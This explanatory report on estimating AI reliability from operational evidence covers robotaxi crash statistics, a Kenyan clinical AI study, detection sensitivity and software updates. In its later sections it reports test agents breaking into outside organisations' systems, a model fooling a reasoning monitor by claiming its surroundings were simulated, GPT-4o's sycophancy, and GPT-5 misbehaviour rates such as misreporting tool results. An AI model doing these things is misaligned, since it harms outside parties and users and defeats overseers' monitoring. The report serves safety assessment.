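A car without a monitor may still be supervised remotely. Motorhead found five Tesla crashes in which a remote operator was driving, three of them after January 2026. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the operator took over. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its remote operators step in, as UA.News reports in *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* (2026), so its driverless miles include an unknown number of interventions. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that its remote staff advise the cars but don't drive them. It described one exception, a tool for moving a blocked car at up to 2 mph, which it said it had used only in training.

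In October 2026, Tesla published a safety report on 3.1 million miles without a monitor, from 22 January to 18 October. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) gives the company's counts and its estimates for human drivers over the same distance. The last two columns of this table follow from those estimates:

| Event | Tesla's count | Tesla's estimate for human drivers | Chance of a zero at the human rate | 95% upper bound, relative to the human rate |
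|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with an injury | 0 | 9.1 | 0.01% | 33% |
| Collision that sets off an airbag | 0 | 4.1 | 1.7% | 73% |
| Collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | 0 | 0.52 | 59% | 580% |

The zero for pedestrians and cyclists is almost worthless as evidence, because cars as dangerous as human drivers would probably have produced it too. The zero for injuries would be impressive if Tesla had counted injuries the same way for robotaxis and human drivers. For its own cars, Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla Mag describes one case that this rule leaves out, in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi at a stop sign and someone went to hospital. Leaving out such crashes is reasonable if the human estimate leaves them out too.

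Other cases are less clear. In September, a robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and one of its two riders reported seeking medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, which draws on an NHTSA filing. If the car had no monitor and Tesla had counted this injury, the upper bound in the first row would rise from 33% to 52%. NHTSA is also examining reports that Tesla's robotaxis broke speed limits near schools, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). The cars hit nobody, so none of the three counts would include these events.

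In December, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this included supervised driving. On 25 October, Tesla's own counter showed about 3.6 million driverless miles, about 540,000 more than a week earlier. At that pace, it would have reached about 6.5 million by the day of the announcement. The fleet may have grown quickly enough to make up the difference, or the new total may include miles driven with monitors, which are evidence of how reliable the car and monitor are together rather than the car alone.

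### An AI aid for clinicians in Nairobi

When an AI system only gives advice, the people it advises act as its supervisors. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied such a system at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. The tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows green if it detects no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore it.

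Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

From March onwards, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool, those who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They also made 32% fewer errors in taking histories and 10% fewer in ordering tests. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%. These shares are rough because doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

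The study found no significant difference in patients' reported recovery. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. The later randomised trial in 16 Kenyan facilities, described in the previous section, also found no significant difference in how often treatment failed.

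How much the tool helped depended heavily on the people using it. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could have been chance. Penda also ran the tool silently for the clinicians without access, so it could compare how the two groups' visits ended. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then made the tool faster, coached the clinicians who had it and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of their visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at about 40%. A hospital that installed the same tool without the coaching might see an effect closer to that of the first month.

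How the tool would perform alone is much harder to judge. Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, and none involved harm caused by the tool's advice. But clinicians made every decision and could reject bad advice, so the lack of harm is weak evidence that the tool would be safe if it decided on treatment by itself. The reports also include one death in each group, both after visits in which the tool had raised red alerts. In one case the clinician had no access to the alerts, and in the other it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

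The doctors' ratings offer some evidence about the tool's own judgement. The doctors found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of the visits where the tool's final signal on the diagnosis was green, and in 46.2% of those where it was red. The colours therefore help to distinguish wrong diagnoses from right ones, but if Penda let the tool approve every green diagnosis without a clinician, about a fifth of those diagnoses would be wrong by the doctors' standard. More than half of the red alerts would be about diagnoses that the doctors accepted.

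### Attention to a system that seldom fails

When a supervised trial goes well, the supervisors have less to correct. In the refund pilot, staff found one wrong payment in 250. If the retailer improved the agent tenfold, the rate would fall to one in 2,500. Someone who checks 100 payments a day would then find an error about once every five working weeks, and would have to stay alert in between.

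People often miss an automated system's failures when they supervise it alongside other work. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers carry out simulated flight tasks by hand while also monitoring an automated system. After about 20 minutes, the volunteers were much worse at noticing failures when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they noticed failures well in both conditions. Office staff who check refunds between other jobs are more like the volunteers who had several tasks.

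In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and federal investigators concluded that the operator supervising it had been distracted by her phone. According to Schwall and colleagues, to keep its operators in Phoenix attentive, Waymo chose people with good driving records, trained them about fatigue, restricted their use of phones and continually monitored them for drowsiness.

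If staff check less carefully as the agent improves, the rate of wrong payments can stay the same and so conceal both changes. Suppose the agent fails on 0.4% of requests and staff stop 95% of its errors, so that 1 request in 5,000 ends in a wrong payment. The retailer then cuts the agent's failure rate to 0.04%, but staff grow used to approving payments and stop only half of its errors, so the rate of wrong payments is still 1 in 5,000. If a later change to the model returned the failure rate to 0.4% and staff still stopped only half of the errors, wrong payments would rise tenfold, to 1 in 500.

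If use grew to 1,000,000 requests a year, staff would have to check about 2,700 payments a day. At two minutes each, that is about 90 hours of work a day, and a manager who has seen months of clean results will be tempted to cut it. Good supervision also took time at Penda, where the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Even with the coaching, the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse towards the end of the study.

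The retailer can measure the agent's own error rate before staff stop checking its refunds. It could release a random tenth of refunds under £20 without a check and have someone audit each one carefully afterwards. If 0.4% of 3,000 such refunds were wrong, the mistakes would cost less than £240. The result wouldn't apply to larger refunds, where fraudsters have more to gain, so staff should keep checking those.

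## Whether failures were noticed and recorded

The rule of three assumes that every failure enters the record, but people can only record the failures they notice. Detection sensitivity is the share of actual failures that the monitoring notices. In this section, s stands for that share. If the failure rate is p, each request has a probability of p × s of producing a failure that someone notices. When the record shows no failures in n requests, the 95% upper bound on p × s is therefore 3/n, and the upper bound on p itself is:

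3/(n × s)

For the 3,000 requests in the refund pilot, the bound depends on s as follows:

| Share of failures noticed | 95% upper bound | Wrong payments a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1 in 800 | 1,250 |
| 50% | 1 in 500 | 2,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 200 | 5,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 50 | 20,000 |

If s is 50%, the retailer needs 6,000 requests without a recorded failure, instead of 3,000, to bound the failure rate at 1 in 1,000. If s is zero for some kind of failure, no number of requests will bound the rate of that failure.

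Sensitivity can be low even when each step of the monitoring works fairly well. Suppose an automatic check flags 80% of wrong payments, a reviewer confirms 70% of the correct flags, and staff log 90% of the confirmed cases. Staff then record only about half of all wrong payments (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.5). When failures are rare, most flags are false alarms, and reviewers get used to dismissing flags, including correct ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the AI company's staff sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, which left the tasks in use for longer than they should have been.

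Sensitivity also varies with the kind of failure, because customers complain less about overpayments than about underpayments. If the retailer hears about 90% of underpayments and 10% of overpayments, and the two are equally common, s is 50%. But the retailer doesn't know how common each is, and if all the agent's mistakes were overpayments, s would be 10% and the bound would be 1 in 100.

### Estimating detection sensitivity

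The most direct way to estimate s is to plant failures and count how many the monitoring catches. The retailer could add 20 wrong payments to the queue that staff check, and block them in the payment software so that no money leaves. If staff catch 16, the estimate of s is 80%, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from 56% to 94%. A cautious retailer would use 56%, which gives an upper bound of about 1 in 560 on the failure rate.

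Planted failures have to resemble real ones. Someone who invents 20 wrong payments in an afternoon will probably produce obvious mistakes, such as a £400 refund for a £40 kettle, and staff will catch more of these than of the subtle errors an agent makes. Staff may also check more carefully if they know that some cases are planted. The extra checking is useful, but the estimate then applies only while the planting continues.

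Random audits avoid the problem of realism because they use real cases. Suppose the retailer picks 300 of its 3,000 requests at random and has an expert reconstruct each one from the original order, the delivery record and the bank statement. If the expert finds every error, these 300 requests count in full towards the bound, and the other 2,700 are weighted by s, the sensitivity of the ordinary monitoring. If s is 50%, the effective number of requests is 300 + 0.5 × 2,700, or 1,650, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 550 if no failures are found. Audits are a poor way to estimate s when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, an audit of 300 requests would find a failure only about a quarter of the time, and one failure is too few to estimate the share that the monitoring catches.

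With two independent checks, the retailer can estimate how many failures both missed. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose staff stopped eight wrong payments during the pilot. A second team later rechecks all 3,000 of the agent's proposed payments without knowing what the first team decided. It finds six wrong payments, four of which the first team had also found. So the first team caught four of the six errors in the second team's list, or two thirds. If it caught two thirds of all errors, and that came to eight, there were about 12:

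8 × 6 / 4 = 12

The two teams found ten different errors between them, so about two remain undiscovered. The first team missed two of the six errors that the second team found. Together with the two that neither team found, this means about four wrong payments probably went out, which changes the pilot's main result. The counts are small, so the true number of errors could easily be 15.

The calculation assumes that the second team is as likely to find an error the first team missed as one it found. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones. Suppose there are ten easy errors, each of which either team has an 80% chance of finding, and ten hard ones, each of which either team has a 10% chance of finding. Each team would find about nine errors, and about 6.5 would be on both lists. The formula then gives 9 × 9 / 6.5, or about 12, although there were 20. If neither team could recognise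 a forged receipt, the number of forged receipts the agent accepted wouldn't affect the estimate at all, because none of those errors would be on either list.

The retailer should therefore choose checks that work by different means. Two employees who read the same message and the same policy will miss mostly the same errors. Counting the goods returned to the warehouse could expose a mistaken refund that looked correct to both of them. A second language model is a weak check if it relies on the agent's own explanation of its actions. After its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic tried new monitors on the transcripts. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the case that worried the company most, because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this.

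### A fault that the tests did not measure

All these methods assume that a checker who looks at a failure can recognise it as one. This assumption can fail when the measurements don't cover the fault, as with OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users by flattering them, confirming their doubts or encouraging their anger. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be harmful, for instance to people who rely on the model emotionally.

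According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update generally did well on the company's standard tests. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which compared the ratings, preferences and usage of a small share of users who got the new version with those of other users. The users with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but most of their concern was about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its launch process. It decided that the positive results from users outweighed the testers' impressions.

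OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, the problem was clear from usage data and feedback. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test would probably have made the update look even better, because people who enjoy flattery give it a thumbs-up, which registered as success. Training may have made this worse. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test then relied partly on the same kind of rating, so it was not an independent check on a model trained to earn good ratings.

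Experienced testers probably have vague misgivings about many updates that turn out to be harmless, so the case for listening to OpenAI's testers looks stronger in hindsight than it did before the launch. A developer can't cancel a launch every time someone feels uneasy, but it can delay the launch long enough to test the concern, for example by giving the old and new models the same set of mistaken opinions and counting how often each agrees. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and says it will block a launch on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good.

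*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure that occur while every measurement looks normal. In the first, a suitable measurement is possible but nobody has set it up. In the second, none of the available data could reveal the failure. Sycophancy in GPT-4o is an example of the first kind, as is a case Bajaj cites from another researcher, in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the variety of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

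Bajaj classified 53% of 36 publicly documented AI failures as silent, meaning people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, often weeks or months later. A single independent researcher did this work, and the sample is small. The sample also can't include failures that nobody discovered, so it doesn't show what share of all failures are silent.

Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on complained that it is often unclear what to measure, and the retailer could easily choose a bad measure. If it judged the refund agent by customer satisfaction, an agent that gave a refund to everyone who asked would get excellent scores.

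### Failures outside the crash count

A developer may measure one outcome well and still miss a failure that doesn't affect it. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, which is illegal. None of these incidents involved a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), so a crash count would not have included them.

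Much of the evidence came from outside Waymo. Education Week (2026) reports that video cameras on the school district's buses in Austin, Texas, recorded the violations. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, had opened an investigation in October after a similar incident in Georgia. On 5 November, Waymo wrote to the Austin district that software updates had dealt with the problem, but School Bus Fleet reports that the district counted five more violations after that letter. Waymo updated the software again on 17 November. Three days later, the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads when school buses run (Community Impact, *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses*, 2025).

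Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company announced a recall in early December and said its cars now handled such situations better than human drivers. For a robotaxi, a recall means a formal software correction. This one covered 3,067 vehicles (Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026)).

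The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, a car stopped for a school bus and sent a question to a remote Waymo agent. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the agent replied "No" and the car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The NTSB is also investigating a violation on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Phil Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully fix the problem. He expects the NTSB's final report to take one to two years.

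The district had counted 20 violations by 11 December and 23 when the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January. An increase of three is too little evidence to show whether the recall helped. The cars had passed stopped buses a little more than once a week during the autumn. At that rate, the district would have recorded about five more violations in the roughly four school weeks between the two dates, and the difference between five and three could easily be due to chance.

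The counts also don't show whether Waymo's cars were better or worse than human drivers, since they don't include how many stopped buses the cars encountered. Human drivers break this law too, and six vehicles, including the Waymo car, passed the bus on 12 January. The company may be right that its cars do better on average, but a comparison would need the rate at which each group passes stopped buses, measured by the same cameras.

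Without cameras on the buses, Austin's record might have looked the same as that of a city where robotaxis never illegally passed stopped school buses. Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports at least 19 incidents before the recall. The true number may be higher, because a camera records only what happens near its own bus. A robotaxi company could ask bus operators, cyclists' groups and the police in each new city what they have seen. They notice failures that the company's own count leaves out, and they have no reason to play them down.

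The refund pilot has a similar gap. If the agent pays the right amount to the right person but reveals another customer's address in its message, the count of wrong payments stays at zero.

### Failures that nobody reports

In medicine, records of failures often depend on someone filing a report. Medical device manufacturers in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they learn that a device may have caused a death or serious injury, but they can't report failures that nobody tells them about. In 1986, the US General Accounting Office found that fewer than 1% of the problems hospitals had with medical devices reached the FDA. The law has since become stricter, but the figure shows how low sensitivity can be. If the sensitivity, s, were 1%, a device with a million uses and no reported failures could still fail once in about 3,300 uses.

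An AI system's failure can also go unnoticed because it looks like an ordinary clinical mistake. If a system misses a tumour on a scan and the radiologist agrees with it, neither the radiologist nor the patient has reason to suspect a failure. When the cancer becomes obvious a year later, the hospital may record a late diagnosis without connecting it to the software. In 2025, Boris Babic and colleagues examined the FDA's database of adverse events for about 950 devices that use AI. They concluded that the reporting system was inadequate for judging whether such devices are safe and effective.

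The Kenyan studies described earlier show that active checking finds failures that voluntary reports miss. When physicians reviewed clinic records, they found that more than half of a language model's harmful recommendations had entered the clinicians' final notes. Those cases are the most dangerous and the least likely to be reported voluntarily, because a clinician who accepts bad advice usually believes it is good. At Penda Health, staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, while the reviewing doctors found treatment errors in about half of the visits they sampled. Most of those errors probably did no lasting harm, so the two figures don't measure the same thing, but a hospital that relied on the reports alone would know very little about how often treatment went wrong.

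### Failures discovered months later

When people notice a failure late, the record is wrong until they do. In two cases from 2026, AI agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems while being tested by their developers.

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI notified the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September, by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's security team first saw the email the next afternoon.

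OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to report it. The company attributed the second delay to checking the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. The Australian government had not detected the incident, and its investigation will examine why (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). Anyone who had asked both organisations in July would have heard of no incident, and might have taken their agreement as confirmation that none had occurred.

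A competitor's disclosure led Anthropic to discover its own incidents. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days later, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. They involved six runs and three outside organisations. Anthropic was able to reach two of the organisations before it published its findings on 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

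Before the search, Anthropic could have reported 141,006 runs with no known break-in. By the rule of three, that would have given an upper bound of about 1 in 47,000 on the break-in rate. The search found six runs with break-ins, a rate of at least 1 in 23,500, or twice that bound. The runs were not independent, since four of the six attacked the same organisation, but the larger error would have been to assume that any break-in would already have been noticed. Anthropic acknowledged in August that it had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the tests had finished.

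The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic came across it in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The incident was in a set of transcripts that the search had left out. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The overlap between the two searches allows a rough capture-recapture estimate of the total number of incidents. The first search found three incidents, and the second found those three and one more. The estimate is therefore 3 × 4 / 3, or four incidents, which suggests that none remain undiscovered. This is weak evidence because the numbers are so small and the searches were not independent. The same company designed both, and it already knew about all four incidents when it ran the second. The second search also began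 by looking for signs of internet access in the transcripts, so it could have missed an incident that left no such signs. METR's investigation should be more informative because outsiders will decide where to look.

Firms can allow for late discovery if they know roughly how long it takes. Suppose the retailer's pilot ran evenly over three months. From past experience with its own staff, the retailer expects that by the end it will have noticed 90% of any wrong payments from the first month, 75% from the second and 30% from the third, because customers and accountants take time to spot them. The 3,000 requests then count as 1,950:

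1,000 × 0.9 + 1,000 × 0.75 + 1,000 × 0.3 = 1,950

This gives an upper bound of 1 in 650. If the retailer waits until it would have noticed 90% of the wrong payments from every month, and still finds none, the bound falls to 1 in 900 without any new requests. A firm that announces its results on the last day of a pilot misses the evidence it could have gained by waiting.

### Logs that don't separate types of failure

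When someone does notice a failure, many logs record only that it occurred. Salako and Muhammad found that such a log can lead to over-optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor uses conservative Bayesian inference.

In a simplified version of the refund case, the retailer thinks the agent is either good and fails on 1 request in 10,000, or bad and fails on 1 in 1,000. One failure appears in the log. A failure on any given request is ten times as likely if the agent is bad, so the entry favours the bad agent by a factor of ten.

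The log may also show that the failure was a wrong payment and not a wrongful refusal. A sceptic can point out that a good agent's failures might nearly all be refusals, with a wrong payment only once in 1,000,000 requests, while a bad agent's might nearly all be wrong payments. If nothing the retailer knows rules this out, it has to treat the failure as 1,000 times as likely from a bad agent as from a good one. Offsetting that evidence would take about 7,700 further requests without a failure, compared with about 2,600 if the retailer knew only that something had gone wrong.

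The sceptic's argument depends on the type of failure, so an assessor with the less detailed log can't consider it. The calculation still finds the worst case, but only among explanations that treat all failures alike, so it isn't guaranteed to be cautious about details that the log leaves out.

Recording the type of each failure can make a very large difference when the reliability target is strict. In Salako and Muhammad's example, a self-driving car's safety software can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a needed intervention. Before the trial, the assessor is 90% confident that the software fails on no more than about one decision in 9 billion. Until a failure occurs, it makes no difference whether the log records failure types. The first failure comes after about 900 billion decisions, and the assessor wants to know how many more failure-free decisions would restore 95% confidence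 in the original claim.

If the assessor knows the type of failure and has evidence that neither type can be vanishingly rare, the number needed to regain the lost confidence is about 10 trillion. If the log shows only that a failure occurred, the number is roughly a thousandth of that. An assessor who knows the type but lacks the evidence about rarity can never regain the lost confidence, because a good system might almost never fail in this way.

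These figures come from a deliberately pessimistic method, and a less sceptical assessor would require less evidence. Salako and Muhammad also assume that every logged failure is real and that no failures are missing from the log. If a log is already incomplete, they recommend repeating the calculation for each possibility and using the lowest confidence that results. For example, two failures of unknown type could be two needless interventions, two missed ones, or one of each.

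The retailer can easily avoid the problem by adding a few columns to its log before the pilot starts. Besides the type and date of each failure, staff would record the version of the agent, the kind of request, who or what noticed the failure, and when. The retailer could then see which checks find which failures and how long they take, and use this to improve its estimate of s. Staff can fill in these details in a minute when they find a wrong payment, but may be unable to reconstruct them six months later.

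## What an old version's record says about a new one

Suppose the supplier replaced the language model behind the refund agent after 2,000 of the pilot's 3,000 requests. Only the last 1,000 requests tested the current agent, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. At 1,000,000 requests a year, the retailer can no longer rule out 3,000 wrong payments. If the supplier didn't tell the retailer about the change, the retailer would keep quoting 1 in 1,000.

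### When a changed system is still the same one

An agent's behaviour depends on its model's weights (the numbers set by training), its instructions, its tools and its permissions. A change to any of these can cause new failures, but some changes leave part of the old record still applicable. If the retailer raises the agent's refund limit from £50 to £500, the results for small refunds still apply, as long as customers keep making the same kinds of small request. But if the retailer gives the agent access to the customer file, the old record contains no evidence about whether the agent will leak that data, because the old agent had no access to it.

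New weights are harder to assess. Engineers who change one part of a conventional program can often work out which functions the change affects and retest only those. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) explains that this isn't possible for a neural network, because engineers can't trace its outputs to particular parts of its internal structure. The paper concludes that developers must revalidate the whole system after any retraining. For the refund agent, the main exception is anything outside the model, such as the fixed rule that blocks refunds larger than the order. That rule works the same way whichever model proposes the payment.

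Zhao and colleagues make a similar exception for self-driving cars. They count a new software architecture or a thoroughly retrained component as a significant change. But if a simple safety system prevents most accidents, an assessor might treat the car's overall failure rate as roughly constant while its learned software changes. This is only an approximation, since new software makes new mistakes and the safety system may be worse at catching them.

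Frequent small updates can leave a firm with a long record but very little evidence about its current system. If the retailer's agent went through five versions during the pilot, with 600 requests each, the current version's upper bound is 1 in 200. The other 2,400 requests tested different agents, though they are still evidence that the firm's way of producing updates works. To separate the versions, the retailer has to log the version for every request, not only for each failure. Salako and Muhammad say that a car's safety monitor should ideally log the software version and its configuration with every decision.

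### The "proven in use" rules

Industrial safety engineers have long had to decide when a component's past operation counts as evidence. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles, both let a manufacturer argue that a component is "proven in use" even if it was not developed to the standard.

The calculation is the rule of three, with hours in place of requests. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* works through an example from IEC 61508, for a component that may fail dangerously no more than once in 10 million hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 30 million hours of operation without a failure. ISO 26262 requires only 70% confidence, which lowers the total to 12 million hours, but a component that fails slightly too often then has nearly a 30% chance of passing.

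A manufacturer with 10,000 devices in constant use would collect 30 million hours in about four months. If it changed the software every three months and restarted the count each time, no version would collect enough hours to qualify. Analog Devices reports that some engineers also want to restart the count whenever someone fixes a design fault that caused a failure.

A proven-in-use claim requires more than hours of operation, and the 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls the requirements "very demanding". The user needs evidence that the old and new applications are clearly comparable, records of firmware revisions, and a formal system for collecting failure data that separates dangerous failures from safe ones. If the operating environment differs, IEC 61508 requires an analysis of how the differences could matter. The worked example in the guidance to ISO 26262 also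 includes a "change analysis" step (ISO, 2012).

Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, uses an invented example to show why these conditions matter. A supplier has run version 1.4 of its temperature sensor's software on 100 units for a combined total of just over half a million hours without a dangerous failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate should be below about 1 in 170,000 hours, which is low enough for a new customer who can accept 1 in 100,000. The software stays the same, but the supplier has to fit new peripheral chips because the old model is no longer available.

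The new customer's plant reaches extreme temperatures for a few hours every day. In the older plants this happened only in emergencies, and the operators then shut everything down and the software restarted. The new chips report errors more often in extreme heat, sometimes four at once. The third such burst overflows the error log, and the software stops. The sensor now fails about every two weeks, roughly 500 times as often as the upper bound allowed.

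The supplier fixes the log and releases version 1.5. Ladkin argues that the new version can't inherit the record of version 1.4, because it is new software in a new environment and the supplier's method of detecting failures has just proved faulty. The supplier can still keep the part of the program that reads the temperature, because that part hasn't changed and there is separate proof that it works. Isolating a part like this is much harder in a language model, because its knowledge of refund policy and its tendency to trust customers aren't stored in separate files.

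Ladkin also criticises IEC 61508 for accepting past use that is "sufficiently similar". He wants the mix of inputs to be identical, which few businesses could achieve from one month to the next. It is more practical to estimate how much a difference in the mix matters, for example by reweighting the record as described earlier.

### Carrying part of the record across a change

Ignoring the old version's record can waste good evidence, especially when the new version fixes known faults and changes little else. Conservative Bayesian inference, described earlier, lets an assessor count some of that record if they first state how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one.

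Zhao and colleagues apply this to their earlier example, in which 69 million miles without a death were enough for 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as human drivers. The developer then replaces the car's software. To support the same claim, the new version needs a further run without a death:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
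| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A doubt of only 1% requires 19 million miles. With a doubt of 20%, the new version needs far more miles than the old one did, and more than the 69 million the assessor could demand by ignoring the old version. But the 69 million figure depends on 90% confidence that the engineers met their goal, and the assessor with 20% doubt has claimed that confidence only for the old version. An assessor who can justify the same confidence in the new version from tests of that version should do so.

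Doubt about whether the new version is as reliable as the old one limits what the old version's record can show, because that record can't reduce the doubt. In the worst case the method considers, there are three possibilities: both versions are as good as the engineers intended, both fail slightly too often, or the old version is almost perfect and the new one fails slightly too often. A long run without failures by the old version is evidence against the second possibility, but it is fully consistent with the third.

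Suppose the retailer is 90% confident that the old agent met an engineering goal of one failure in 1,000,000 requests, and 95% confident that the new agent is no worse. It wants to claim that the new agent fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000. The formula from Zhao and colleagues gives these results:

| Requests without a failure | Confidence in the claim about the new agent |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
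| 30,000 by the old agent | 93.8% |
| 40,000 by the old agent | 94.0% |
| 30,000 by the old agent and 10,000 by the new one | 97.6% |

Once the old agent has handled 30,000 requests, another 10,000 add almost nothing to confidence in the new agent, while 10,000 handled by the new agent remove more than half of the remaining doubt. As in the earlier example of linked outcomes, an extremely long failure-free record for the old agent eventually lowers confidence in the new one, which would fall to 46% after 3,000,000 requests.

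*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* finds a similar limit when the system stays the same and the conditions change. In its example, a car moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. About 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves extending the method to software updates for future work.

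All of this depends on where the confidence in the new version comes from. The retailer's past updates may offer little support for it. Even if none of 20 updates made the agent worse, up to 14% of such updates could still do so, by the same reasoning as for failures. To rule out a rate above 5%, the retailer would need about 60 harmless updates in a row. It could get evidence much faster by giving the new agent the requests the old one has already handled and comparing the results.

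### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI has tried this on a large scale with ChatGPT. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the company's method, which it published in June 2026. It has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
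2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for a grading model, and count how often each kind occurs. Freeze these rates as the forecast.
5. After release, use the same grading instructions on real conversations with the new model, and compare the results with the forecast.

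The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to false claims of having finished a task. The data came only from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. The researchers left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to either.

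For three of the four versions, the researchers could compare a forecast with what happened after release. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered a forecast on 6 March 2026, before the release. They improved the simulation and registered a new forecast on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. Most of the published figures use this later forecast. It is a fair test of the method, but it came too late to inform the decision to release.

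### How accurate the forecasts were

Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were remarkably close and others were badly wrong. This table shows three of each, as rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing the results of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Stating in its reasoning that it is being tested | 10 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
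| Presenting facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

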